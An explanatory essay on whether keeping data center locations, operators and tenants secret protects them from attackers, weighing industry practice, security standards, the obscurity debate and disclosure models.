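# Secrecy of data center locations and the limits of obscurity as a defense

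## What can be kept secret about a data center, and from whom

A data center is a building full of computers and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. Banks, hospitals and websites keep their records in data centers, and AI companies use them to train and run models. Some operators put their name on the gate, while others buy the land through another company, put up no sign and decline to confirm the address, citing security as one reason. People disagree about whether this secrecy protects anything.

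Most of the largest sites are campuses, which are groups of data center buildings on one site that usually share power and an operator. Where a campus ends is partly a convention. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks 96 large AI sites using satellite images and permits, counts buildings as one data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart), run AI chips and have the same hardware owner or facility operator. The companies that run data centers on the largest scale, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, are called hyperscalers.

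### Owner, operator and tenant

The company people associate with a data center may not own it. In colocation, a company rents space, power and cooling in a data center that another company owns. IEEE's *Data Centers* explains that the colocation operator manages the shared building, while each tenant controls its own servers. The Christian Science Monitor's *How your cloud data ended up in one Virginia county* gives an example from 2021, a building in Ashburn, Virginia, where several companies kept servers in gated racks. The staff maintained the machines, power and cooling but could not access the information on the servers.

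At the top of the market, the chain of companies is longer. The campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI is the flagship of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (Robb, 2025) reports that Lancium found the land and supplies the power infrastructure, while Crusoe puts up the buildings. Press reports quoted by the technology writer Siegler name Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital as the site's owners, with Oracle leasing it for 15 years. Oracle also owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Under an earlier plan, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics, Microsoft would have leased from Oracle on OpenAI's behalf. "Tenant" here therefore means any company whose computers or workloads occupy a site, which at Abilene includes both Oracle and OpenAI.

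O'Brien (2026) reported in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want* that Crusoe is also building two data centers and a power plant for Microsoft beside the OpenAI campus. These arrangements are public, but if they weren't, someone who knew only the location of the tract could not tell which rival was in which building.

### Megawatts in everyday terms

Electricity is the usual measure of a data center's size. The average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, according to the EIA's *Energy use in homes*, which is an average of 1.2 kilowatts. A 10-megawatt (MW) data center running at full capacity therefore uses as much electricity as about 8,300 homes, a 100 MW one as much as 83,000, and a 1-gigawatt (GW, or 1,000 MW) one as much as 830,000. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts traditional data centers at 10 to 25 MW and equates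 100 MW with 100,000 households. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, the city of Seattle uses about 1 GW on average.

AI accounts for the jump in size. A rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, draws around 10 kilowatts in a conventional data center and more than 100 when filled with Nvidia's recent AI chips. So ten megawatts can power about a thousand conventional racks, or fewer than a hundred racks of those AI chips.

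Two power figures often circulate for the same site, and confusing them leads to errors. IT power is the electricity used by the computers alone. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI puts it 20 to 50% higher. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* gives 824 MW of IT power for a campus that Data Center Dynamics lists at 1.2 GW in total. The Epoch AI page also estimates that the campus has the computing capacity of about a million Nvidia H100 chips.

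### Seven separate secrets

When a data center's location is called secret, the operator may be trying to hide the address, the building's purpose, the name of the operator, the name of the tenant, the capacity, the interior layout, or the workload (what the computers are doing). Some of these can easily become known while others stay secret.

In an invented example, Heron Ridge LLC buys 300 acres outside a small town. It is a shell company, a company with an uninformative name that an operator uses to buy land or file papers. The county records the sale, so the address is public from the first day, though nobody has reason to look it up. Some months later, Heron Ridge applies for an air permit, the official permission to run equipment that pollutes the air, for sixty backup generators. Few businesses other than data centers need that many, so the application reveals the site's purpose. Next,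 the local utility submits a large-load filing, a document that a utility, grid operator or regulator requires before a very large electricity user can connect. The filing lists a load of 150 MW under a code name. A reporter then matches the shell company's officers to a known developer, which identifies the operator.

Three things about Heron Ridge remain secret. The tenant's name appears only in the lease and in a nondisclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that binds officials or firms not to reveal a project or the company behind it. The planning office has kept the floor plans off its website at the developer's request. Only the tenant knows whether the machines are training an AI model or storing photographs. A newspaper could fairly call Heron Ridge a secret data center, though a skeptic could fairly object that anyone can drive up to the fence.

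In April 2026 Applied Digital (2026), a developer and operator, announced a lease at its Delta Forge 1 campus. The company disclosed the campus's capacity (430 MW), its size (more than 500 acres), and the value of the lease (roughly $7.5 billion over 15 years). It described the tenant only as a "U.S. based high investment-grade hyperscaler" and did not say which town the campus is in.

Official security advice also recommends keeping a data center's layout secret. *Data centre physical perimeter and building risks for owners*, from the British government's protective security agency, NPSA, recommends keeping sensitive design information off public planning portals and giving customers security details only under an NDA. This advice concerns the inside of the building, so an owner can follow it even if the site's address is public.

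### Who is looking, and what they can spend

How much about a data center can be kept secret depends on who is looking, and the people who might look have vastly different resources. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. The classes come from an earlier study of AI model theft by the same research organization, RAND, so they fit physical attacks only loosely. The table uses them for hostile seekers. Residents and journalists are not attackers, so their rows are estimates that don't use the classes.

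| Who is looking | What they mostly want to know | What they can spend |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves | Address, purpose, layout | One person, days to weeks, $1,000 to $10,000; more for an organized gang |
| Lone attackers | Address, and often whose site it is | One person, days to weeks, $1,000 to $10,000 |
| Organized groups, such as terrorists and crime syndicates | Address, tenant, layout | About ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
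| Competitors | Tenant, capacity, opening date | Up to $1 million if they resort to industrial espionage |
| Residents | Purpose, operator, use of power and water | Evenings and little money, but they live there |
| Journalists | Operator, tenant, terms of the deal | Weeks of paid time and skill with public records |
| Foreign states | All seven, the workload included | From 100 people, a year and $10 million up to 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion |

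The attackers' budgets cover the entire operation, so only part of the money can go toward finding the data center. For the most capable attackers, the budgets also overstate what a search costs. RAND notes that a state with hacking infrastructure already in place pays far less for one more operation than the full price of building the capability. Similarly, a government that already photographs the world from orbit pays almost nothing extra to look at one more site.

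Insiders do not fit this scale. RAND puts them in the same class as crime syndicates because they have little money but a great deal of access. They also already know where the data center is, and a big project has many of them. Epoch AI reports that Abilene had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

Residents know the least about a data center project at the start but are among the best informed later. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, reported from an industry conference that elected officials sign NDAs while a developer is still comparing sites, and that residents may learn of the project only after the deal is signed. Once construction begins, "all the workers working out there tell the whole town," said Stacie McDonald, who handles communications for developers. She called the result "the worst kept secret ever".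 In Boyce, Louisiana, residents objected to agreements that had kept the negotiations from them, according to Hawkins (2026) in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*.

McDonald gave commercial reasons for these NDAs and did not cite security. Developers do not want neighboring towns to learn which properties are under consideration, and they want to protect the tenant's name, the financing and the engineering plans. Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI promised during 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments, though the promises do not always cover their partners and contractors. Much of the secrecy around data centers thus has nothing to do with attackers, and evidence that it annoys a town or helps a negotiation does not show whether it helps defend a data center.

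### Obscurity and search cost

Obscurity protects a site only while an attacker doesn't know where it is or what it is for. Unlike a fence, which works even against an attacker who knows all about it, obscurity stops working once the attacker discovers the secret. Until then, the attacker must spend time and money, and risk exposure, to find and identify the site. NPSA takes a similar view in its advice on hostile reconnaissance, the scouting that precedes an attack. The defender aims to keep attackers from getting the information they need, or to make the risk of detection too high if they try.

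Whether obscurity works depends on the attacker's resources. Suppose, as a made-up example, that finding an unmarked building takes three days and $500. For RAND's weakest class of attacker, an amateur with several days and $1,000, that is half the money and much of the time, and some amateurs will give up. For a group with $1 million, it is 0.05% of the budget. A general claim that obscurity works, or that it does not, is therefore incomplete unless the attacker is specified.

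An unlisted address also hinders only people who have to go to the building in person. *Data Centre Security*, British guidance for owners, rates attempts to disrupt service, whether by physical attack or destructive cyberattack, as less likely than attempts to steal or degrade data. Many data thieves never go near the building. In one of the guidance's case studies, a person in Turkey claimed in 2021 to have broken into more than 100 of T-Mobile's servers in the United States.

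Secrecy is also weak because only one person has to do the hard searching. If that person publishes the address, everyone else can find it with a web search. Much of this work is now open-source intelligence, which draws on material anyone may lawfully obtain, such as permits, news and commercial satellite images, and the people who do it often publish what they find.

How much an attacker must search also depends on whether any data center will do. Loudoun County, Virginia, had more than 100 of them by 2021, in a district that the county's economic development director had named Data Center Alley as a marketing slogan. An attacker with a grudge against the industry in general doesn't need to search, but one with a grudge against a particular company must find that company's buildings. Some people do target a particular company's data center. A militia supporter pleaded guilty in 2021 to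 plotting to blow up an Amazon data center in Ashburn.

Hiding that a data center exists therefore differs from hiding who owns or uses it. To hide its existence, a company has to keep the land, construction, power lines and cooling equipment from being noticed, which gets harder as the site grows. An unmarked building and a discreet landlord may be enough to hide the company's identity, and size is much less of an obstacle. Epoch AI's researchers consider the locations of gigawatt sites hard to hide because satellite images show the cooling equipment, but they say they often do not know for sure who is using the computers inside.

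### Three positions

Supporters of secrecy, including Amazon, its best-known practitioner, argue that attackers need time and risk being noticed when they search for an unmarked, undisclosed building, and that this is a useful addition to fences and guards. Skeptics argue that anyone capable of serious damage can find the building anyway, so secrecy protects nothing and may take the place of defenses that would. Advocates of disclosure argue that locations should be public because secrecy harms residents, officials and researchers more than it harms attackers.

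This disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. One question is whether outsiders can find the sites, how much effort that takes, and how many of the seven secrets they learn when they do. Another is whether finding the sites matters to attackers. If those who have struck data centers already knew the address, or did not care which building they hit, making the sites harder to find would have made no difference. A third is whom the secrecy keeps uninformed in practice. If foreign states can learn what is hidden but neighbors cannot, the secrecy burdens the neighbors and gives little protection against those states.

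Some observers worry about hidden capacity, meaning AI chips running at sites unknown to outsiders. For the largest sites, this worry makes sense only if someone can conceal a campus that draws as much power as Seattle.

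## The case for unmarked buildings and undisclosed addresses

### Amazon's policy

In 2012 Stephen Schmidt, chief information security officer of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, told a conference in Sydney that most AWS employees did not know where its data centers were. According to The Register's *AWS CISO needs permission to visit his data centres* (2012), Schmidt said AWS left the addresses off its intranet, which "helps with protection", and deliberately built nondescript data centers. Even Schmidt could not visit a data center unannounced. Customers could not visit at all, because he thought they would learn nothing useful from a tour.

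The policy is much the same today. In its current security FAQ, AWS calls the locations "strictly confidential information" and says that it discloses them only to employees and contractors with an approved business need to be on site. AWS says it does this to protect "the security and privacy of customer data".

AWS gives this answer to customers who want the locations for their disaster recovery plans. They have good reason to ask, because two data centers on the same flood plain make poor backups for each other. AWS refers them to its list of security controls and an auditor's report. It also suggests spreading their work across its Availability Zones, which are physically separate groups of data centers. Customers therefore have to trust Amazon and its auditor about that separation, which they could check on a map if they had the addresses.

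### From code name to unmarked building

An operator that wants to keep a data center unnoticed starts long before construction. It gives the project a code name, asks local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements, and uses a shell company to negotiate for the land and apply for tax breaks. The finished building has no sign, and the operator gives the address only to people who have to go there.

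Google did much of this in The Dalles, Oregon, where it began building its own data centers. In 2006 Computerwoche reported that a Delaware company, Design LLC, had negotiated the land purchase for Google and that the city manager had signed an NDA with it. The manager would say only that Design LLC was constructing the buildings, although Google had by then confirmed that it was building in the town. Markoff and Hansell (2006), writing in the New York Times, called the design and even the nature of the center "a closely guarded corporate secret". Reporters knew the location and the operator before the site opened, but not the capacity. According to Willamette Week's *Welcome to Googleville*, few people knew whether the buildings held hundreds of servers or thousands.

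Google used more names for its later projects. The Los Angeles Times' *Google reaped millions in tax breaks* (2019), a story from the Washington Post, drew on records an advocacy group had requested from local governments. Google had negotiated through shell companies in five of the six data center localities that replied. Its representatives used a code name when they first approached Midlothian, Texas, in 2016, and asked officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before naming the developer. Google identified itself a year later.

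VentureBeat (2019) reported that a company called Sharka negotiated the tax break and site plans in Midlothian, while a second company, Jet Stream LLC, negotiated for the land. A landowner who had heard of Sharka would have had no reason to connect it with Jet Stream. In May 2018 the city approved more than $10 million in tax breaks, and two months later it revealed that the developer was Google. Sharka changed its main address to Google's headquarters.

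Amazon has used one subsidiary, Vadata, for many projects. In 2015 Vadata negotiated a $2.7 million tax break for a data center at a classified federal communications complex in Virginia, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Amazon Plans Virginia Data Center to Serve Federal Clients* (2015). According to the same article, the largest operators commonly use subsidiaries to obscure their connection to a project. Reusing a name makes it less effective, because anyone who has linked it to the operator can recognize it in later filings. In at least one rented building, Amazon used the name "Vandalay Industries" on badges, according to an internal list that WikiLeaks published in 2018 and that UCI Libraries describe.

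More recent projects follow the same pattern. Meta used a company called Laidley LLC for its data center in Richland Parish, Louisiana. For Applied Digital's campus in the same state, Hawkins found NDAs under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel".

The buildings are plain. Ingrid Burrington drove around Northern Virginia looking for Amazon's sites and described the trip in *Why Amazon's Data Centers Are Hidden in US Spy Country* (Defense One, 2016). She mostly saw warehouses and anonymous colocation buildings. One was easy to overlook despite its water tanks, generators, high fences and cameras. Those features are hard to avoid, and an informed observer can use them to identify the building.

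### What the written standard recommends

ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard that catalogs security controls for organizations of all kinds, supports some of these practices. *Information Security, Cybersecurity and Privacy Protection* (2022), from the Bureau of Indian Standards, reproduces it in full. Its guidance on securing offices, rooms and facilities includes keeping critical facilities away from places open to the public. Where applicable, buildings should be unobtrusive and "give minimum indication of their purpose", with no obvious signs inside or out that information processing takes place there. Unauthorized people should not have ready access to directories, internal phone books or online maps that show where confidential facilities are. AWS followed this last recommendation when it left the addresses off its intranet.

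Other controls in the standard apply the same idea inside the site. Organizations should keep the design of their alarm and camera systems confidential, because disclosure can help burglars avoid detection. Only staff who need to know about a secure area should be told about it.

The standard gives secrecy fairly modest support. It presents these measures as guidelines to consider. The advice on unobtrusive buildings is one of four suggestions under one of fourteen physical controls, and most of the other controls concern things like walls, locks, alarms, cabling and power supply. An organization can follow the advice by leaving a sign off an office block. The standard does not mention shell companies, and a campus of several hundred acres can be conspicuous even without signs.

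### The security argument

Supporters of secrecy treat it as one layer of security among several. AWS's *Perimeter Layer*, Amazon's account of its physical security, starts with guards, fences and intrusion detection. Anyone who wants to enter must apply with a business reason, and AWS revokes the access when the work is done. An undisclosed address adds an obstacle before the fence, and part of the case for it is its low cost. Leaving off a sign costs nothing, and restricting a list of addresses costs very little. If an attack could shut down services that millions of people use, even a small reduction in its likelihood would justify that expense. Shell companies and NDAs are harder to defend on cost because they involve legal fees, and in many towns they also damage goodwill.

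Secrecy most obviously stops opportunists, who would act against a data center if they noticed one but won't spend days looking for it. *Buildings house secret servers that keep the Internet running*, a 2011 news feature, gives a small example of a data center going unrecognized. It describes a former printing plant in Chicago that its owner, Digital Realty, and the trade journalist Rich Miller called the world's largest repository for servers. The building had 63 generators, guards at both entrances and cameras outside, but a tourist who had come to photograph the architecture said it was a shame the place was vacant.

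A casual passerby can miss even an enormous data center, but the tourist was not looking for one, and a historic building in a dense city is about the easiest place to hide one. Miller also mentioned Apple's data center in rural North Carolina, which had no identifying signs, "but everybody knows what it is".

Secrecy could help even against a patient attacker who would eventually find the address, because the search might expose them. Someone who cannot look up an address has to ask people or search in person, and either gives staff and guards a chance to notice. Under Amazon's rule almost nobody has a legitimate reason to ask where a data center is, so a stranger who asks should stand out. NPSA's advice on hostile reconnaissance uses the same reasoning. It works only if the search brings the attacker into contact with someone who might raise the alarm, which does not happen if the attacker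 finds the address online.

Secrecy also partly conflicts with deterrence. Conspicuous guards and cameras may persuade an attacker to go elsewhere, but they also mark the building as worth attacking. Which effect matters more probably depends on the site. A low profile may hide a data center on a street of identical warehouses, but a large campus alone in farmland will attract attention anyway, so its owner loses little by making the defenses visible.

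### Commercial reasons

The simplest commercial reason for secrecy is the price of land. An owner who knows that the buyer is one of the world's richest companies can ask for more, and buying through a shell company hides the buyer's identity until the sale closes. The Washington Post story reported that Google's secret negotiations appeared to have led to favorable prices, citing 850 acres in Council Bluffs, Iowa, that Google bought for a dollar in 2008. But the seller was a nonprofit foundation that works with the city, so the price looks more like an incentive to attract the project than a result of secrecy.

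Operators also want to keep secrets from competitors, though these concern what is inside the building more than where it is. Metz reports in *Super-Secret Google Builds Servers in the Dark* that around 2010 Google removed the light bulbs from its cages in a colocation data center and sent in technicians with miners' lamps on their helmets. The manager who told the story assumed that Google was hiding custom-built equipment from rivals renting space beside it. The city of Lenoir, North Carolina, agreed to treat Google's energy and water use, number of workers and size of investment as trade secrets. Google explained that competitors could use such figures to draw conclusions about its technology. Not all operators guard these figures as closely, at least for a whole region. In a fact sheet, AWS (2026) disclosed that Amazon withdrew about 996 million liters of water in Northern Virginia in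 2025.

Landlords also keep their tenants' names secret. Digital Realty would not say who rented space in the Chicago building, although it was willing to discuss the building itself. Developers of far larger sites now do the same. In May 2026, Hut 8 announced a lease worth at least $9.8 billion at its Beacon Point campus in Nueces County, Texas, which has approval for up to 1 GW. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the tenant. Since the campus and the county are public, withholding the tenant's name could hinder only an attacker targeting a particular tenant.

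The least familiar reason for secrecy is securities law. Wes Cummins, the chief executive of Applied Digital, told Hawkins that this was the main reason his company used NDAs. Because the company is publicly traded, a possible new campus counts as material nonpublic information, which is information that could move the share price and that investors don't yet have. Cummins said that local officials often don't know the insider-trading rules and that an NDA keeps them from breaking those rules by accident. He admitted that the agreements feel "sneaky to people".

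An NDA does not stop a signatory from trading stocks. WBHM (2026) reported that U.S. Representative Julia Letlow signed an NDA with Meta's Laidley LLC in 2024, began buying stock in Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia within months, and did not disclose the trades for more than a year, although the legal deadline is 45 days.

The reasons for secrecy differ in what operators need to hide and for how long, which gives outsiders a rough way to judge which reason applies.

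| Reason | What it keeps secret | From whom | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Address, purpose, operator | Attackers | As long as the site runs |
| Land price | The buyer's name | Landowners | The sale closes |
| Competition | Equipment, capacity, use of power and water | Rival operators | The information is out of date |
| Tenant confidentiality | The tenant's name | Competitors and the public | The tenant agrees to disclosure |
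| Securities law | The project itself | Investors | The company announces it |

By this measure, the secrecy in Midlothian was mostly commercial. Google dropped it soon after the city approved the deal, before work on the site began. A company worried about attackers would have had more reason to keep quiet once there was something to attack. Amazon stays silent while its buildings are in use, which fits a security motive, but its motives may be mixed because an undisclosed address also hinders competitors, protesters and reporters.

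### Operators that publish their locations

Data center operators have long differed in how much they disclose about their facilities. Miller (2005), in *The Challenge of Security By Obscurity*, described a company in Gilbert, Arizona, that cited security in refusing to disclose the location of its 184,000-square-foot disaster recovery center but offered a virtual tour on CD. Waging Nonviolence's *The cloud is not the territory* (2014) found that some operators gave clients tours while others withheld even a public address.

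Google has moved from secrecy toward openness. In 2007 it let journalists from the local newspaper into its data center in The Dalles, Oregon, but their editors had to sign a nondisclosure agreement. Data Center Knowledge's *Inside Google's Oregon Data Center* (2007) interpreted the visit as an attempt to balance operational secrecy with community relations. Google now has a public web page for the site, *Join our team*, which gives a contact address and the company's total investment in Oregon, more than $7 billion. Facebook, now Meta, was more open about its technology and published its data center and server designs for others to copy.

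Some local governments have also managed without secrecy. In West Feliciana Parish, Louisiana, the parish president declined to use NDAs for a $10 billion data center. Officials posted the land purchases, the water and power agreements and the signed contract on the parish website, Hawkins reported, and construction went ahead.

This variation weakens any claim that a large operator has to hide its addresses. Google has as much to lose from an attack as most companies, yet it accepted public knowledge of its Oregon data center's location. Disclosure could still add some risk, and Google may have valued its neighbors' goodwill more than a little extra protection.

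### Governments that withdraw infrastructure data

In 2026 the argument for obscurity gained support from the German government. On January 3 arsonists damaged high-voltage cables in Berlin and cut off power to about 45,000 households in freezing weather, some of them for days. A far-left group claimed responsibility. According to Clean Energy Wire's *Berlin arson attack power outage triggers calls to put security over transparency*, the energy industry association BDEW responded that German law forces network operators to publish sensitive information and so presents it "on a silver platter". BDEW wanted public authorities and open-source platforms to publish less about the location of critical facilities.

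Chancellor Friedrich Merz also held that protecting critical infrastructure takes precedence over the desire for transparency, according to the German government's *Better protection for infrastructure in Germany* (Bundesregierung). On January 29 the federal parliament passed a resolution asking the government to review infrastructure information that was already public and remove it where possible. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, noted that the infrastructure protection act parliament adopted did not itself prohibit publishing the locations of energy and water networks. However, the government promised a further bill.

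The state of Berlin acted sooner, with a law of April 1 that exempts information about critical infrastructure from the state's freedom of information act and open data rules (Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt für Berlin, 2026). The state government (Senat von Berlin) had justified its bill, *Gesetz zur Änderung des Berliner Datenschutzgesetzes und weiterer Rechtsvorschriften*, by citing the changed security situation and several attacks on the city's power supply.

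The law also permits video surveillance of such sites without the usual notices. Berlin's interior senator, Iris Spranger, argued that warning signs would draw attention to the facilities, which is also the argument for leaving data centers unmarked. heise online's *Missing Link* objected that cameras deter people only if they are visible.

In November the federal interior ministry followed with a draft law that applies more directly to data centers. It would exempt information about several sectors, including energy, water, information technology and telecommunications, from the federal freedom of information act (Reuter, 2026, *Innenminister will Informationsfreiheit durch die Hintertür einschränken*). Opponents called the security concerns a pretext. They pointed out that authorities can already withhold sensitive data, and that the government recently had to admit in court that it had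 no evidence of such data ever getting out through a freedom of information request. The critical infrastructure expert group AG KRITIS shared the aim of protecting infrastructure but rejected secrecy as the means (Atug, 2026, *Stellungnahme zum Gesetz zur Anpassung von Transparenz-, Veröffentlichungs- und Informationspflichten*).

The German measures show how serious a government can become about making targets harder to find after an attack, but they are weak evidence that published data helped the attackers. heise online's *Security First* reported that the coalition was acting on a suspicion that the arsonists could have used public site plans. Two months after the attack, the police had arrested no one, so nobody outside the group could say what sources it had used.

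Baack (2026) reported in August, in *An diesen Orten sollen bundesweit neue Rechenzentren entstehen*, that Germany's federal government does not disclose where companies plan to build new data centers. By then, a project called Heiße Luft ("hot air") had published its own map of the planned sites.

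## The case that hiding a data center does not protect it

Critics of undisclosed addresses often start from the computer security slogan "no security through obscurity". The slogan comes from work on ciphers and software, so it may not hold for a building. Critics also make arguments that don't depend on cryptography, such as that many people have to know where a data center is.

### Kerckhoffs's principle applied to a building

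The idea behind the slogan dates from 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need to be secret and must cause no harm if the enemy captures it. By the system he meant the tables, code dictionaries and machines. Only the key, a word or number that determines how the cipher scrambles a message, has to stay secret. A combination lock works the same way. A burglar can buy the same model and take it apart, but still needs the combination to open someone's safe.

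Kerckhoffs reasoned that if too many people held a secret code dictionary, the enemy might capture it in any engagement where one of them fought, even if all of them were loyal. A key is easier to protect because, under his third requirement, users must be able to memorize it and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget the part about changing the key.

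The biggest problem with hiding a data center is that its location is almost impossible to make secret again once it leaks. An operator can replace a stolen password in minutes, but replacing a leaked address means building another data center. In *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2004) wrote of secrets in general that "once they're lost, they're lost forever".

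*Security by Obscurity*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives two more reasons why keys make good secrets. People can use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage. They can also calculate how hard a random key is to guess. A 128-bit key, for example, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Nobody can calculate how long a stranger would take to find an unmarked building, so its owner doesn't know how much protection a secret address provides. The owner also may not know when an attacker has found the address, because the attacker has no reason to announce it.

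The same post concedes that soldiers sometimes have to break Kerckhoffs's rule. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to keep the ship's route secret. A data center can't be encrypted either, but its address has to stay secret for as long as the building operates, while the navy can pick a new route for each voyage and only has to keep it secret until the ship arrives.

Some of the other things operators hide are more like keys, which can be replaced if they are exposed. A tenant can move its work to another building, and a company can register a new shell company for its next project. The objection about irreplaceable secrets is therefore stronger against hiding the address than against hiding who is inside.

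Schneier (2002), in *Secrecy, Security, and Obscurity*, concluded that outside cryptography Kerckhoffs's principle becomes a guideline that a system should have as few secrets as possible, because each one is a way for it to fail. A cipher needs only one secret, its key, but airline security depends on dozens, held by different groups of people. By this guideline, a data center should keep its access codes and alarm settings secret but remain secure if its address is published.

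### Too many people know

In November 2008, members of the North American Network Operators Group (NANOG) mailing list, which serves engineers who run internet networks, argued about secrecy while discussing an underground data center in Sweden. Måns Nilsson said that people in the business knew where such sites were, but not widely enough to make posting the locations on the list acceptable. Mezei (2008), in *an over-the-top data center*, replied that this attitude did not deter anyone who wanted to do harm, though he saw some advantage in banks using unmarked buildings.

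Mezei's main example was the carrier hotel, a building where many network companies install equipment and connect to one another. He argued, in a passage quoted in *an over-the-top data center* (Gilmore, 2008), that such a building can't be secret because all those companies need physical access to it. Deepak, in the same work, estimated that the ten largest companies together might have 500,000 employees, and said that if that many people know where a building is, "it's not a secret". He admitted that he had no proof, and 500,000 is surely too high a count of the people who know the location, since most people at a phone company never need to know where its equipment is.

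A location is harder to keep secret when more people know it. Suppose, hypothetically, that each person who knows an address has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making it public in a given year, independently of the others. With 50 people, the secret has a 95% chance of lasting the year (0.999⁵⁰). With 3,000 people, roughly the workforce on the Abilene site in July 2025, the chance is 5%. Real people don't act independently, and not every disclosure reaches an attacker. But the calculation shows why choosing insiders a little more carefully can't make up for having so many of them.

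Amazon restricts the address to employees who need it, but builders, the electric utility, fiber companies and neighbors also know that the building exists, and most of the neighbors haven't signed a nondisclosure agreement. These people may not know whose building it is, however, so a roofer who knew the project by a code name could reveal the site but perhaps not the tenant.

Outsiders also compile lists of data centers. In *an over-the-top data center*, Golding (2008) told the NANOG mailing list that public sources and commercial databases already covered every colocation site in the world, with street addresses and satellite photos. Christesen, the founder of one such directory, Data Center Map, was surprised when companies complained that he was exposing their secrets, since he had taken the data from public sources and from the providers themselves. *Secret data center locations* (Christesen,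 2009) reports that about 5% of the data centers in his directory were listed without an exact location, mostly because a few large providers had strict policies. Some of the industry's largest and most critical buildings used their street address as their name.

These were mainly colocation buildings, which have to attract customers and admit many companies. A hyperscaler's own building has fewer visitors, so the evidence from 2008 and 2009 applies to it less directly.

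### Berms, customers and false confidence

Claburn (2008), in *Amazon Pitches The Security Of Its Cloud*, noted that an AWS white paper promised "nondescript facilities" and, for critical ones, "military grade perimeter control berms", earth banks that stop vehicles. Claburn thought such eye-catching berms undermined any attempt to escape notice. If so, the buildings that most need protection are the hardest to disguise. When disguise and berms conflict, critics have a good argument for keeping the berms, because they don't depend on secrecy.

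An opinion piece in Data Center Dynamics, written shortly after AWS opened data centers in Britain and Canada, called secrecy about data center locations "bogus". The writer had once covered a data center in a business park on a former airbase. The company's spokesman told him about the Cold War museum there and a famous UFO sighting, and those details were enough to find the site's name with a web search. After the writer printed the name, the spokesman was happy for the UFO sighting to stay in the article but begged him to remove the name for security reasons.

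The piece also argued that customers need addresses. AWS was opening in new countries partly so that customers could keep their data there, and the writer doubted that they could be sure it stayed there without knowing where the buildings were. On an Amazon community page, one customer said that the software company SAP required a street address before licensing software to run in the cloud. Another argued that, as a customer, he was effectively "within Amazon" and so entitled to know. Lacking an address is a real inconvenience, but having one would not prove where the data is stored. Customers would still have to trust Amazon or an auditor for that.

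The writer also suspected a marketing motive, since a cloud with no address seems less like a collection of warehouses. Christesen, too, called secrecy a marketing stunt that gives clients a "false sense of security". He conceded that some clients demand it, but suggested that anyone who needs that much secrecy should build a private data center instead of renting space in a shared one.

False confidence would do the most damage if operators spent less on guards and fences because they thought nobody could find their data centers. None of these critics shows that this happens, and Amazon is a poor example because it has berms. False confidence is more plausible among customers, who can't inspect the building and may take a secret address as a sign that the rest of the security is good.

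### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

The piece in Data Center Dynamics argued that because obscurity is "a dud strategy in cyberspace," it must also fail in the physical world. Peter Swire, a law professor who had been the Clinton administration's chief counselor for privacy, studied this inference. He began with the programmers' saying that there is no security through obscurity and the military's saying that loose lips sink ships, which can't both be right everywhere.

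Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes his 2004 model, which classifies disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders, either by teaching them to fix a weakness or by alerting more of them to it. The combinations give four cases.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: secrecy achieves almost nothing | Open source: disclose |
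| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: keep it secret | Information sharing: tell defenders, if possible without telling attackers |

How well secrecy works depends largely on whether attackers can try repeatedly. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) uses the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may catch the first trespasser, but survivors and their friends will walk around it, and one of them may post its location online. The defender can restore the surprise by filling in the pit and digging another elsewhere. Secrecy fails for firewalls and mass-market software because attackers can easily probe them many times and share what they learn.

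An attack on a building is expensive and often ends in arrest, so it is more like the first encounter with Swire's hidden pit. Searching for the building is more like probing software, because someone can do it from a desk as often as they like. They can also pass on the result, and the owner can't move the building in response. Aitel (2004), a security professional, objected to Swire's paper, arguing that computer and physical security differ in kind because people notice a stolen chair but may not notice a hack. By that test too, an attack on a data center is a physical event, while an online search for its address resembles a hack that nobody notices.

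Publishing an address does little to improve a building's defenses, so an address belongs on the left side of Swire's table. The usual argument for open source software, that programmers around the world can examine published code and repair it, doesn't apply to a location. If attackers don't know the address and can't easily learn it, the military case applies and secrecy helps. If they know it or can easily learn it, the address is already in the public domain and hiding it achieves almost nothing. The critics' case therefore depends on evidence about what attackers can find, which the slogan doesn't provide.

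### What RAND found in 2004

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, American agencies removed maps and other location data from their websites. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency asked RAND whether such data helped attackers, and RAND published its answer in 2004 as *Mapping the Risks*. The report estimated attackers' demand for the data by working out what information hypothetical attacks on many kinds of targets would require. To measure the public supply, RAND searched more than 5,000 federal web pages and identified 465 programs, offices and initiatives that published location data.

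From these they chose the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to contain sensitive information. At most 37 of them, fewer than 6%, looked useful to an attacker. Fewer than 1% were both useful and hard to replace from other sources, and none was critical, meaning an attack would be impossible without it. RAND's *Publicly Available Federal Geospatial Information of Little Unique Use to Terrorists* (2004), the press release for the study, reported that four databases were both useful and unique, and that agencies had since withdrawn all four.

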